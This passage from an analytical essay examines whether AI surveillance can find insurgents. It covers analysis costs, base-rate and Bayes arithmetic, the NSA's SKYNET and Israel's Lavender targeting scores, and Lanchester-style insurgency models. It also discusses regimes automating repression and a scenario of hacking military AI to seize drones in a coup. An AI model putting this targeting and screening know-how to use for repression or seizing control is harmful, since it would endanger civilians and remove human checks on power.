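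Watching all of them would cost $95 billion, nearly as much as all the American intelligence agencies combined. A state fighting an insurgency would more likely start with one city. Analysing footage from 10,000 cameras at Google's 30-cent price costs $9.5 million a year, which many governments could afford.

Software that searches video from a typed description also makes the analysis more useful. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes a Financial Times article saying that older tools offered only a few dozen preset searches. Officers can now look for what a European official called "behaviour, not objects", such as a car that keeps passing the same spot. Neither Schneier nor the passage he quotes gives an error rate.

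### Listening to everyone, or fitting everyone with a tag

Speech is far cheaper to analyse than video. Suppose ten million people each spend ten minutes a day on the phone. With two people on each call, they would produce about 18 billion minutes of conversation a year. If each second of speech takes 25 tokens, the rate at which Google bills one of its audio models, processing it all with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would cost $8 million a year, or 82 cents a person. Listening to it all would take 152,000 people working full time, far more than the Stasi's entire staff.

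AI probably saves a state searching for insurgents the most money by analysing phone calls. The state must still pay to intercept the calls, and a model cannot analyse a conversation that the state cannot intercept or decrypt. Insurgents also have more reason than most people to avoid using the phone.

In a philosophical thought experiment that goes much further, everyone on Earth wears a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck, to prevent any individual from using some future weapon to destroy a city. AI classifies what each wearer is doing, and human officers review anything suspicious and send police or a drone if necessary. At $140 per person per year, covering 8.2 billion people would cost $1.15 trillion a year, a little under 1% of world output.

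The $140 is an assumption about what the system might one day cost, not an estimate of what it costs now. At 30 cents per million tokens, analysing images taken every ten seconds by a single camera on each tag would cost $946 a year per tag. The price would have to fall about sevenfold, to about 4 cents, before the analysis alone fitted into $140. That could happen within a few years, but it would leave nothing for the tags, the network or the officers. If each wearer triggered one five-minute review a month, the reviews would occupy 4.1 million officers full time.

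Real surveillance budgets are hard to compare with this. The National Interest's *The Shrinking Price of Mass Surveillance* repeats an estimate that the US National Security Agency (NSA) cost $574 per taxpayer a year. With about 140 million taxpayers, that would be $80 billion a year. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden put the agency's 2013 budget at about $10.8 billion, or $77 per taxpayer. Even the lower figure divides the budget by the number of taxpayers rather than the number of people watched, many of whom live abroad.

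### What gets cheaper more slowly

Linking records to people can be cheap if the registers exist. India enrolled more than a billion people in Aadhaar, its biometric identity system, for roughly a dollar each. In rich countries, companies have already collected much of what a state would want. Patel writes that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a bank, phone company or email provider. This is a little too strong, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the police generally need a warrant to demand a week or more of phone location records. But American agencies can avoid the warrant by buying data from brokers. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposes closing this loophole.

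Insurgents often live where such data are scarce. In a district where people pay in cash, share phones and have no reliable addresses, somebody has to collect information door to door before there are any records for software to link.

Cameras have become cheaper, though not as quickly as some sellers suggest. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, has boasted that its body cameras cost $70, while normal ones cost "I don't know, $7,000", according to 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here*. A street camera also needs a pole, power, a connection and someone to clean the lens, all of which would cost money even if the camera were free.

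Checking flagged people is mostly skilled labour. AI can do much of the desk work, such as reading a suspect's messages and comparing them with travel records. The other work involves talking to neighbours, meeting informers or watching a house. On Bankston and Soltani's figures, a week of covert surveillance by car costs $46,200, so watching 1,000 flagged people for a week would cost about $46 million, and most of them may be innocent because insurgents are rare.

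False alarms also disrupt the places that surveillance systems are meant to protect. Some American schools have installed AI weapon detectors that mistook notebooks for weapons and missed real weapons. One administrator described the resulting confusion as "the least safe day", according to 404 Media.

Then the state has to arrest and hold people. The American federal prison system spends more than $40,000 a year on each prisoner, enough to analyse footage from more than 40 cameras.

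An invented city shows how the costs combine. Its 10,000 cameras each cost $700 a year to install and maintain. The system flags 2,000 people a year, and checking each one takes 100 hours at $50 an hour. The city detains 200 people at a cost of $45,000 each.

| Yearly cost | At 2026 prices | Analysis ten times cheaper | Also twice as many flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | $7.0 million | $7.0 million | $7.0 million |
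| AI analysis | $9.5 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Checking flags | $10.0 million | $10.0 million | $20.0 million |
| Detention | $9.0 million | $9.0 million | $9.0 million |
| Total | $35.5 million | $26.9 million | $36.9 million |

A 90% fall in the price of analysis cuts the total cost by only 24%. If the city then runs more searches and doubles the number of flags, it spends more than before. But if AI also takes over 60 of the 100 hours each check takes, at negligible cost, checking 4,000 people costs only $8 million and the total falls to $25 million. Whether cheaper analysis saves money therefore depends largely on how much of the checking is desk work.

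Automation can also extend to punishment, if the penalty is small. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) compares future systems to speed cameras "on steroids", which would detect almost any violation and fine the offender immediately. A state could block someone's bank card or train ticket in the same way. This might discourage a shopkeeper from supplying insurgents, but it would have less effect on a fighter who already expects prison or death.

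### Could a regime do without people?

Obedience may be the hardest thing for a state to secure. East Germany's rulers had one employee or informer for every 59 citizens and still lost power within weeks. Patel attributes this to the border guards who refused to shoot people trying to cross the Berlin Wall in November 1989. The guards had received no clear orders that night, and officers at one crossing decided to open the gate as the crowd grew. On either account, the regime depended on armed men who were unwilling to kill for it.

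The worry is that AI could remove a ruler's dependence on people. A ruler today needs thousands of them to read files, guard buildings and break up protests, and has to be careful about what to order because they may not obey. That restraint would disappear if machines did the work. *Liberty by Design* applies the point to institutions generally, arguing that companies, armies and governments all fail if enough people walk out, but a fully automated one would answer only to its leaders.

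Amodei argues that an automated drone army could carry out unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to, and that AI could infer intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available data. He says both could happen quickly or in secret, before courts and parliaments reacted.

Replacing analysts with AI would also make abuses easier to hide, because fewer people could leak them. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues) describes secret risk scoring of travellers in the United States and of welfare claimants in the Netherlands, which legislators learned about only through leaks. Grimes's highest estimate is that each insider has about a 0.02% chance per year of exposing a secret. At that rate, a programme with 10,000 staff has an 86% chance of a leak within a year, while one with 100 staff has a 2% chance.

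Many insurgents have relied on sympathetic clerks, bribed policemen and soldiers who deserted with their weapons. Those who provoke a government into atrocities also hope that some of its own forces will be appalled. None of this works against a machine that follows orders. In the extreme case, a regime could find every organiser early, suppress every protest without asking anyone to shoot, and outlast its founder because no successor would need the army's support. Both armed and peaceful resistance would then be close to impossible.

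Patel sees no obvious way for citizens to use AI to restore the balance. AI multiplies whatever power people already have, and the government begins with a monopoly on force.

Automation would remove the restraint of human refusal, which sometimes works but has never been dependable. *Liberty by Design* goes too far in claiming that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under direct orders. In June 1989, five months before the Wall opened, Chinese troops killed hundreds and perhaps thousands of people in Beijing. A general who refused to lead his troops against the protesters went to prison, and other units carried out the crackdown.

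AI could make a regime much harder to overthrow long before it replaced all the police and soldiers. Suppose a ruler can spend $5 billion a year on buying the loyalty of 500,000 of them, or $10,000 each. If AI allows the ruler to manage with 50,000, each can receive $100,000, and the secret police have a tenth as many people to vet.

### What the regime would still depend on

An automated regime could still misjudge its people, because frightened citizens censor themselves. More intrusive monitoring might help, since people find it hard to hide their views at home for years. But the regime would have few reliable cases to learn from, because the most successful conspirators are those it has not caught. Even arrests are a poor guide if local police picked up the wrong people to meet a quota.

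The regime would also need suppliers and technicians. Nazzaro (2026), in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, reports that Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over how far the military could use the company's AI for surveillance and for compiling information about Americans. Patel adds that the dispute covered autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk when the company refused to drop its restrictions. Patel condemns the threat to Anthropic's business but accepts that an army cannot let a contractor hold a "kill switch" over technology it relies on.

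This dependence is already weak for watching cameras. A government can download an open model, whose files anyone may copy and run, and no company can then switch it off. Patel expects open models to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028 at the latest. His $30 billion estimate uses the price of an open model in 2026, so open models may already be good enough to take notes on camera feeds. Chips, power supplies and repair skills are harder to copy. A poor state that buys a complete system from abroad may depend on foreign engineers to keep it running, and has to trust them not to leave themselves a way in.

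Robots' abilities are a more immediate limit. Drones can watch, follow and kill, but much police work involves tasks like searching a flat with a family in it, calming a quarrel or bringing out a suspect alive, and robots cannot yet do most of this. People may also oppose simpler machines. According to 404 Media, the police equipment maker Axon proposed patrolling schools with Taser-armed drones, then shelved them after public outrage and resignations from its ethics board.

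A state that automates strikes before it automates arrests will tend to kill people it could have questioned, such as couriers who might have identified their contacts. Because the state loses that information, cheap machines could push it back towards the indiscriminate violence that better information was supposed to replace.

An attacker can also take control of automated forces. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* discusses a scenario from the research group Forethought, in which someone hacks military AI systems during a constitutional crisis, disabling some and seizing others. A plotter who wants 10,000 soldiers has to persuade many people, any of whom may report the plot, whereas one intrusion or one disloyal technician might be enough to seize 10,000 drones run by a single control system. The regime can reduce this risk by dividing control among several systems and teams, but it would then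 have to trust more people.

Legal controls on autonomous weapons could in principle preserve some of the restraint that soldiers provide. Amodei wants courts and legislatures to oversee these weapons, perhaps by giving judges or a legal review panel an off switch, and wants to ban their use at home. Such rules could make a coup harder in a democracy that adopted them in time. A dictator would have no reason to adopt them, so opponents of an existing dictatorship would have to hope that its machines still needed many people to run them.

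## Can a monitoring system find the few insurgents without accusing the many?

Even a state whose police or drones obeyed every order would have to know whom to send them after. A single test applied to a whole population will usually flag many more innocent people than insurgents, because insurgents are so rare. Several tests together can do much better if they make different mistakes.

### The arithmetic of rare insurgents

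Suppose that 5,000 of a country's ten million people are insurgents. The base rate, meaning the share of the monitored population who are insurgents, is then 0.05%, or one in 2,000. A monitoring system flags 90% of the insurgents, but also 1% of everyone else. Each innocent person it flags is a false positive.

The system flags 4,500 insurgents (90% of 5,000) and 99,950 innocent people (1% of 9,995,000). Its precision, the share of flagged people who really are insurgents, is 4,500 out of 104,450, or about 4%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the precision for any set of figures:

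precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. The top of the fraction is the share of the population who are insurgents and get flagged, and the bottom is the share who get flagged, whether or not they are insurgents.

Although the system wrongly flags only 1% of innocent people, 96% of the people it flags are innocent. An official who hears the first figure may mistake it for the second and conclude that a flagged person is 99% likely to be an insurgent.

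A flag still raises the chance that a person is an insurgent from one in 2,000 to one in 23. That makes it a reasonable guide to whom the police should look at next, but a terrible reason to arrest anyone. If each check takes 100 hours, as in the invented city with 10,000 cameras, checking all 104,450 flagged people would occupy about 5,800 officers for a year.

Catching more insurgents barely improves precision. If the system flagged all 5,000, precision would rise only to 4.8%. Reducing false positives raises precision much more. It is 31% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 82% at 0.01%.

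The proportion of insurgents in the population matters just as much. In a district where 2,000 of the 100,000 residents are insurgents, the original system would flag 1,800 insurgents and 980 innocent people, so 65% of those flagged would be insurgents. It would probably make more mistakes there than elsewhere, because people who live among insurgents ring the same numbers and visit the same houses as the insurgents do.

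### The calibration dilemma

The detection rate and the false positive rate both depend on the threshold at which the system flags people. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian call the choice of threshold "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", because a low threshold provokes a backlash and a high one misses real threats. Three invented settings for the country of ten million show how steep the trade-off can be.

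| Threshold | Insurgents flagged | Insurgents missed | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,500 | 2,500 | 9,995 | 20% |
| Middle | 4,500 | 500 | 99,950 | 4% |
| Low | 4,950 | 50 | 999,500 | 0.5% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low finds another 450 insurgents and accuses another 900,000 innocent people, some of whom may join the insurgents as a result. Having officers verify every flag reduces the harm but creates a queue, so the system loses the speed that justified buying it. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between accusing innocent people and missing insurgents, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash", as officials tighten controls at sensitive moments and then loosen them abruptly when public anger becomes dangerous.

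Their main example is China's health code, which rated people green, yellow or red during the Covid-19 pandemic. A red code could stop someone from travelling, entering public places or even leaving home. Some people received red codes by mistake and went into quarantine with no clear explanation and no workable way to appeal. In 2022 local officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red on purpose to stop customers of troubled rural banks from travelling to a protest. That November, people across the country demonstrated against Covid restrictions, holding up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of the restrictions, but the authorities also detained some of the protesters.

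This is good evidence that a government can push automated control too far, but weaker evidence of a problem with thresholds. The Henan officials targeted the bank customers deliberately, so a more accurate system would not have helped those customers. Lockdowns confined whole neighbourhoods, whatever colour people's codes were. The health code also screened for infection rather than dissent.

Some evidence suggests that surveillance reduces unrest despite its errors. *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) cites a study in The Quarterly Journal of Economics which suggests that fewer people protest once public safety agencies acquire the technology. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute such calm to self-censorship. They consider it fragile because it lasts only while people believe in the system, and they point out that Iran's street cameras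 did not prevent the uprising of January 2026. Both findings could be right, since fear may suppress most protests and make the remaining ones harder to foresee.

### Would better AI remove the trade-off?

Anastasopoulos and Lian answer no, because dissidents are rare, people adapt to surveillance, and officials feed the system false figures to please their superiors. They imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, and they argue that no amount of processing power would change this.

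But the result depends on the 99% accuracy rate, which better technology can improve. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a million instead of one in 100, it would flag about one innocent person along with the ten threats. Any imperfect system has to trade false alarms against missed threats, but a better system produces fewer of both. The rarity of insurgents determines how accurate a system has to be, but it does not prove that no system can be accurate enough.

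One in a million is hard to achieve with a single test, but a state can use more than one. Suppose the country of ten million gives everyone it has flagged a second test, with the same error rates as the first and independent errors. The second test flags 4,050 of the 4,500 insurgents (90%) and about 1,000 of the 99,950 innocent people (1%), so precision rises from 4% to 80%.

Another form of Bayes' rule shows why the improvement is so large. Each independent test multiplies the odds that a flagged person is an insurgent by d/f, which here is 0.9/0.01, or 90:

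odds after n tests = b/(1 − b) × (d/f)ⁿ

The odds that a person is an insurgent start at 1 to 1,999 and rise to about 1 to 22 after one positive test, 4 to 1 after two and 365 to 1 after three. After the third test, 3,645 insurgents and only ten innocent people would remain under suspicion. However, each test misses a tenth of the insurgents who reach it, so 1,355 of the original 5,000 would escape.

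The later tests can be slower and more intrusive than the first, because the state applies them to about 104,000 people instead of ten million. For example, it could use software to read those people's messages and no one else's.

It is hard to make the tests independent. A travelling salesman whose phone moves like a courier's will also look like a courier to a second program that studies phones. Suppose that 5% of the innocent people who fail the first test are certain to fail the second for the same reason, and the rest have the usual 1% chance. The second test then flags about 5,950 innocent people instead of 1,000, and precision is 41% instead of 80%. If the share certain to fail again is half, precision is 7%, hardly better than with one test.

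Two tests are more likely to be independent if they use different kinds of evidence, such as phone records and a fingerprint on a bomb. A review by someone who has already seen a high score is not an independent test. In a study of the Israeli army's digital tools, Human Rights Watch (2024) warns of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's output even when other information contradicts it.

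Insurgents also change whatever gives them away. If the first test's detection rate falls from 90% to 30%, it flags only 1,500 insurgents but as many innocent people as before, and its precision drops to 1.5%. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, according to The Jerusalem Post, and an internal Israeli audit found that the software could not tell the code from ordinary talk. A filter with that weakness must either flag people talking about fruit or miss messages about bombs. Current language models should be better at using the rest of the conversation to tell the difference, at least until the insurgents choose a code that fits in more naturally.

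States also have few labelled examples, the confirmed cases used to train and test the software. A bank finds out which payments were fraudulent when its customers complain, so it can keep correcting its system, but a state seldom learns which insurgents it missed.

Anastasopoulos and Lian are therefore too pessimistic about the mathematics. Their points about adaptation and false figures are more convincing, especially for a dictatorship whose police falsify the records.

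### Starting from a known suspect

A state can avoid much of the problem by starting with a known insurgent and investigating that person's contacts. Suppose the insurgent has 100 contacts, five of whom are also insurgents. That 5% rate is a hundred times the rate in the whole population. The same single test would flag four or five of the insurgents and about one of the 95 innocent people, so about 83% of the people it flagged would be insurgents.

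This advantage shrinks as the search widens. If each of the 100 contacts has 100 contacts of their own, the next circle contains up to 10,000 people. If 50 of those are insurgents, the base rate is 0.5% and precision falls to 31%. Tracing contacts also misses anyone with no link to a person the state has already found, and insurgents organise in cells partly to limit such links.

Anastasopoulos and Lian similarly think AI can reliably confirm the identity of someone the state already suspects, but is far less reliable at sifting millions of people whom the state has no grounds to suspect. Under Bayes' rule this is a difference of degree, because what changes most is the base rate, though they call it a difference "not of degree but of kind". A hundredfold increase in the base rate is enough to make a useless system useful.

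Even a search for a known face produces false positives in a large enough crowd. If cameras wrongly match one passer-by in 1,000, a station with 100,000 passengers a day produces 100 false matches daily. An officer can resolve most of these by checking an identity card, but no document proves that a person is not an insurgent.

### SKYNET

The NSA tried the harder approach, screening without a suspect, in Pakistan. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces leaked NSA slides from June 2012 about a search for couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. Instead of tracing known couriers' contacts, analysts scanned the records of about 55 million phones for similar patterns of travel and calls.

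The analysts had only seven couriers' phones to learn from. They held back each phone in turn, trained the software on the other six, and checked whether it could tell the seventh from randomly chosen Pakistani phones. The first method had a false positive rate of 20%. A better one reduced this to 0.18%, but only "if we're allowed to miss half of them", as the analysts wrote on one slide. They then added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008%.

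A false positive rate of 0.18% among 55 million phones would mean about 99,000 false positives, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016). A rate of 0.008% would still mean 4,400. Even if Pakistan had 1,000 such couriers, which seems a high estimate, the version with the lower rate would find 500 of them and wrongly flag 4,400 other people, so only about 10% of the people it flagged would be couriers.

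The error rates are doubtful. Seven phones are too few to measure a miss rate, because a program that finds three or four of them might find anywhere from about 10% to 90% of couriers in general. The analysts also kept only those extra phone numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns, then used travel patterns to look for more, which may have made the software seem better than it was. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a critic of SKYNET, nevertheless told SC Magazine that the algorithm was a good one.

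Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, had the highest score of the people who had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. According to Privacy SOS, the US government had labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and put him on a watch list. A reporter who travels to meet militants can look much like a courier, so another test based on phone records would probably have flagged him again.

However, the NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, while a random 500 would have included fewer than one on average. The software had therefore found a real pattern, though the slides do not show how many of the other 479 phones belonged to couriers.

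The slides are strong evidence of what the NSA tested, but not of what it did with the results, which they describe as preliminary. They don't show that the United States killed anyone because of a SKYNET score, so the title of the Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* goes well beyond the evidence in them.

### Lavender

In Gaza, by contrast, Israeli officers have described scores that led directly to air strikes. The Lavender system scores each resident on how closely they resemble known militants, as Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research. It uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which the software learns from some confirmed militants and treats everybody else as unknown.

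*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), a +972 Magazine investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Lavender system flagged up to 37,000 people early in the war. Its sources said that almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents had a score from 1 to 100. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the flagged people by hand and concluded that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers act on Lavender's output without examining the intelligence behind it.

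A precision of 90% is less surprising in Gaza than in most countries. American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 members, according to the Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024). That is more than 1% of the population, over 20 times the base rate in the invented country. If 3,700 of the 37,000 people were errors, the false positive rate was about 0.16%, close to SKYNET's 0.18%. At its rate, SKYNET would flag 99,000 other Pakistanis along with a few couriers, but almost the same rate is compatible with 90% precision in Gaza.

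The 90% figure may be too high. It implies that Lavender found 33,300 real militants, which is more than the pre-war estimate for Hamas, although the system also looked for members of the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad. One source said that the training data included civil defence workers, which would have taught the system to flag people like them. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition of a militant, they would have counted those people as correct identifications.

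An officer told Abraham that the threshold also changed: on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Suppose 27,000 of the 30,000 people with the highest scores are militants, and a lower threshold adds 7,000 people, half of them militants. Overall precision falls only from 90% to 82%, but each added person is as likely to be a civilian as a militant.

The sources said that the review before a strike on a suspected junior militant could take as little as 20 seconds and checked only that the target was a man. This is nearly worthless as a second test because it clears women, about half the population, but no wrongly flagged men, such as someone whose brother in Hamas gave him a phone. It can multiply the odds that a flagged person is a militant by only about two, compared with 90 for the second test in the invented country.

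One officer defended the system, saying he trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. There is no published error rate for comparable strikes planned without Lavender, so the 10% figure doesn't show whether people would have made fewer errors.

The Israeli army rejects this account. In its *IDF Response as Sent to the Guardian*, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said analysts must examine every target independently. In a Washington Post article republished by the NZ Herald, the army also claimed that such tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the process more accurate.

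The dispute revived in September 2026, when Abraham and Szor presented *‘NAZA’* (2026), their documentary about the bombing. It features 24 soldiers who worked in intelligence or directed fire, according to the film's website. The army first objected that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. In October it issued a more detailed rebuttal, again denying that it let AI select targets (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*).

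A scoring system of this kind almost certainly existed. The army denies using one, but its own officers have publicly suggested otherwise. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200 gave a presentation about a tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was either Lavender or another tool with the same underlying technology.

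The figures of 37,000 people, a 10% error rate and 20-second reviews are less certain. They come from unnamed officers who spoke to one journalist, and the film adds more witnesses but involves the same journalist. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to them. It nevertheless concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

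The army and its critics agree that an analyst should examine each target independently, but they disagree about whether analysts did so. If such examinations had cleared nine out of ten wrongly flagged people, the number of errors would have fallen from 3,700 to 370.

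## How accurate must intelligence be to shrink an insurgency?

Intelligence has to be accurate enough that the state removes insurgents faster than its mistakes create new ones. If every civilian the state harms by mistake leads one person to take up arms, more than half of its strikes must hit real insurgents. If each mistake produces ten recruits, the threshold is 91%. These numbers come from a model that Moshe Kress and Roberto Szechtman of the US Naval Postgraduate School published in 2009. They built it from much older equations for battles between armies.

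### From open battle to guerrilla war

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described how two forces wear each other down when everyone can see the enemy. Let G be the number of government soldiers and I the number of insurgents. Each insurgent kills α soldiers per unit of time, and each soldier kills γ insurgents. The two forces then change at these rates:

dG/dt = −αI

dI/dt = −γG

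*Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare* (Kress, 2020) shows that G soldiers and I insurgents are evenly matched in open battle when γG² = αI², where γ and α are how deadly each soldier and each insurgent is. Because the number of fighters is squared, an army of 10,000 would beat 1,000 insurgents unless each insurgent were at least 100 times as deadly as each soldier.

Few insurgents would accept such a battle. In Deitchman's *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962), the insurgents can aim at the soldiers, but the soldiers can only fire blindly into the area where the insurgents are hiding. Kress (2014), in *Analytic Modeling of Insurgencies*, writes the insurgents' losses in terms of P, the size of the population they hide among:

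dI/dt = −γG × I/P

If 1,000 insurgents hide among a million people, an army that cannot identify them hits an insurgent with only one shot in 1,000. With 10,000 soldiers, it is no more effective than ten soldiers who can see their targets. Deitchman concluded that states would find it extremely difficult to win with fewer soldiers per guerrilla than earlier successful states had needed.

Real armies have partial intelligence. The intelligence level, µ, is the fraction of intelligence reports that correctly locate insurgents. At µ = 1 the fighting follows Lanchester's model, and at µ = 0 it follows Deitchman's.

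If civilian casualties are ignored, firepower can make up for poor intelligence. Kress calculates how much deadlier each soldier must be in a version of the model where the army knows which area the insurgents occupy. With no intelligence beyond that, the army must double its kill rate. The required increase falls to about 65% at µ = 0.1, less than 25% at µ = 0.5, and less than 8% at µ = 0.8. A general who relied on this model might therefore reasonably spend on weapons before informers.

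### The accuracy threshold

The advice changes if the shots that miss the insurgents hit people whose relatives may join them. Kress and Szechtman (2009), in *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard*, add this effect through the recruitment response, θ, which is the number of new insurgents produced by each civilian harmed by mistake:

dI/dt = −γG[µ + (1 − µ)I/P] + θγG(1 − µ)(1 − I/P)

The part before the plus sign is the insurgents' losses from accurate reports and lucky hits. The part after it is their recruits, θ for each civilian harmed.

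To see whether the state can finish the insurgency off, suppose that hardly any insurgents are left. I/P is then practically zero, and the equation shrinks to

dI/dt ≈ γG[θ(1 − µ) − µ]

The number of insurgents keeps falling only if µ is greater than θ(1 − µ), which is the same as

µ > θ/(1 + θ)

| Recruits per civilian harmed (θ) | Accuracy needed (µ) | Change in insurgents after 100 strikes at µ = 0.6 |
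|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | −50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −20 |
| 2 | 0.67 | +20 |
| 10 | 0.91 | +340 |

To shrink the insurgency, the state must hit more than θ insurgents for every civilian it harms. In the invented country of ten million people, a state that acted on every flag from a single screening test would harm 22 innocent people for each insurgent it hit. The insurgency would grow if more than one in 22 of those mistakes produced a recruit.

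The army's size and firepower affect how fast the insurgency shrinks or grows, but not which of the two happens. If the state's intelligence is below the threshold, sending more soldiers only makes the insurgency grow faster. Above the threshold, the state can still lose if the insurgency starts out large enough to destroy the army first.

Accurate identification is not enough to pass the threshold, because bombs also harm bystanders. Suppose a state identifies its targets with 90% accuracy, and each of 100 air strikes also harms two bystanders. It hits 90 insurgents and harms 210 civilians, so the insurgency grows if θ is above 0.43. Perfect identification would raise that limit only to 0.5. Arresting the same 100 people would raise it to 9, and a wrongful arrest probably creates fewer recruits than a death. Abraham's sources said that early in the Gaza war the army accepted up to 15 or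 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, while the army says it assesses every strike individually. At such ratios, Lavender's accuracy would make almost no difference to the limit.

### Where the insurgency settles

If µ is constant and below the threshold, the insurgency does not grow for ever. As insurgents become a larger share of the population, even misdirected fire hits more of them. Setting dI/dt to zero gives the size at which losses and recruits balance:

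I* = P(1 − 1/((1 − µ)(1 + θ)))

In a population of one million with θ = 1, this containment level is about 91,000 insurgents at µ = 0.45, 19,600 at µ = 0.49 and 2,000 at µ = 0.499. Most insurgencies are much smaller than 91,000 in a million. If µ were constant, an insurgency could stay small and stable only if intelligence were almost exactly at the threshold. That would be a strange coincidence, so something else must keep small insurgencies going.

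The state also has to replace its own losses. If it sends β new soldiers per unit of time, the army changes at the rate

dG/dt = β − αI

The state can hold the insurgency at I* only if it sends new soldiers at least as fast as the insurgents kill them (β ≥ αI*). For example, if there are 19,600 insurgents and every 20 of them kill one soldier a year, the state needs 980 new soldiers a year. If it sends fewer, its army shrinks until the state loses.

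In 2014 Kress cited Afghanistan and Syria as evidence that states can at best contain an insurgency. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Syrian rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Both collapses are compatible with the mathematics. Kress describes two kinds of stalemate. In one, the state uses relatively little violence, and a small change in the balance of forces can quickly bring it down. The other is more stable but involves much more violence.

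Kress and Szechtman call their model "a best-case scenario" for the state. According to Science 2.0's *Counter-Terrorism*, they assume that the state loses only when its forces are annihilated and that people join the insurgents only out of anger at civilian casualties. But governments often give up long before their army is gone, as the United States did in Afghanistan.

### When intelligence gets worse as the group shrinks

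Kress and Szechtman's main result is that the state cannot eliminate an insurgency, and can at best contain it, if the accuracy of its intelligence, µ, falls as the insurgency shrinks. This could happen because a smaller group leaves fewer traces and fewer people know its members.

A simple formula shows why. Suppose, for illustration, that

µ = I/(I + h)

where h is the number of insurgents at which half of the reports are right. Ignoring lucky hits, the insurgency stops shrinking when I = θh. Let h be 500 and θ be 1. Against 2,000 insurgents µ is 0.8, so 100 strikes remove 80 insurgents and create 20. Against 500 insurgents, 100 strikes remove 50 and create 50. If a lucky raid cuts the group to 250, µ falls to 0.33, and the next 100 strikes remove 33 insurgents and create 67. The group then grows back to 500.

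This fits small, long-lived insurgencies much better than a constant µ does. Szechtman concludes that a government with good intelligence can hold the insurgents down until they realise they cannot win, and then reach a political compromise.

According to Kress, a state can still win if it reinforces its army in proportion to the number of insurgents and at least as fast as they kill its soldiers. Its army then keeps growing and eventually crushes the insurgency, at a "huge collateral cost" to civilians.

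A less bloody option is to act on fewer reports. Kress and Szechtman treat µ as given, but the state can partly choose it. Suppose an army receives 100 reports. Two sources confirm 20 of them, which are 90% accurate, and the other 80 are 30% accurate. If θ is 1 and the army acts on all of them, it removes 42 insurgents and creates 58. If it acts only on the 20 confirmed reports, it removes 18 and creates two, but leaves free 24 insurgents it could have caught.

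### Could AI keep intelligence accurate against the last few?

In Kress and Szechtman's model, containment is the best outcome only if µ drops below θ/(1 + θ) before the last insurgents are gone. They did not consider AI monitoring, but their model implies that if it kept µ above that level as the group shrank from 10,000 people to ten, the state could eliminate the group.

Screening a whole population does not do this by itself, because its precision falls as insurgents become rarer. If the state acts on every flag, precision takes the place of µ. Screening that flags a share d of the insurgents and a share f of everyone else then has an h of roughly Pf/d, so the insurgency settles at about

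I* ≈ θPf/d

In the invented country of ten million, where d is 90%, f is 1% and θ is 1, one test contains the insurgency at about 110,000 members. The country has far fewer insurgents than that, so acting on the test's flags would make the insurgency grow. Two independent tests contain it at about 1,200 members, and three at about 14.

A group of 14 may die out after two unlucky weeks, but the equations leave this out because they treat people as a continuous quantity. Brian McCue makes a related criticism of Lanchester's equations in *Beyond Lanchester*. The Dupuy Institute's description of the book highlights those equations' neglect of chance.

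So better monitoring could turn containment into elimination if the tests were independent. But the last 14 people are probably harder to detect than average, because every earlier search missed them, and d would be well below 90% for them. If d fell to 30% on each of the three tests, the containment level would rise from 14 to about 370.

### Does harming civilians create insurgents?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of θ, because researchers can count attacks more easily than recruits. Deaths are also easier to document than other kinds of harm. *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence* (2015), a study of the targeting database of the Phoenix Program in Vietnam, notes that most research separates killings from arrests, partly for this reason. The evidence can still show whether harming civilians tends to strengthen the insurgents.

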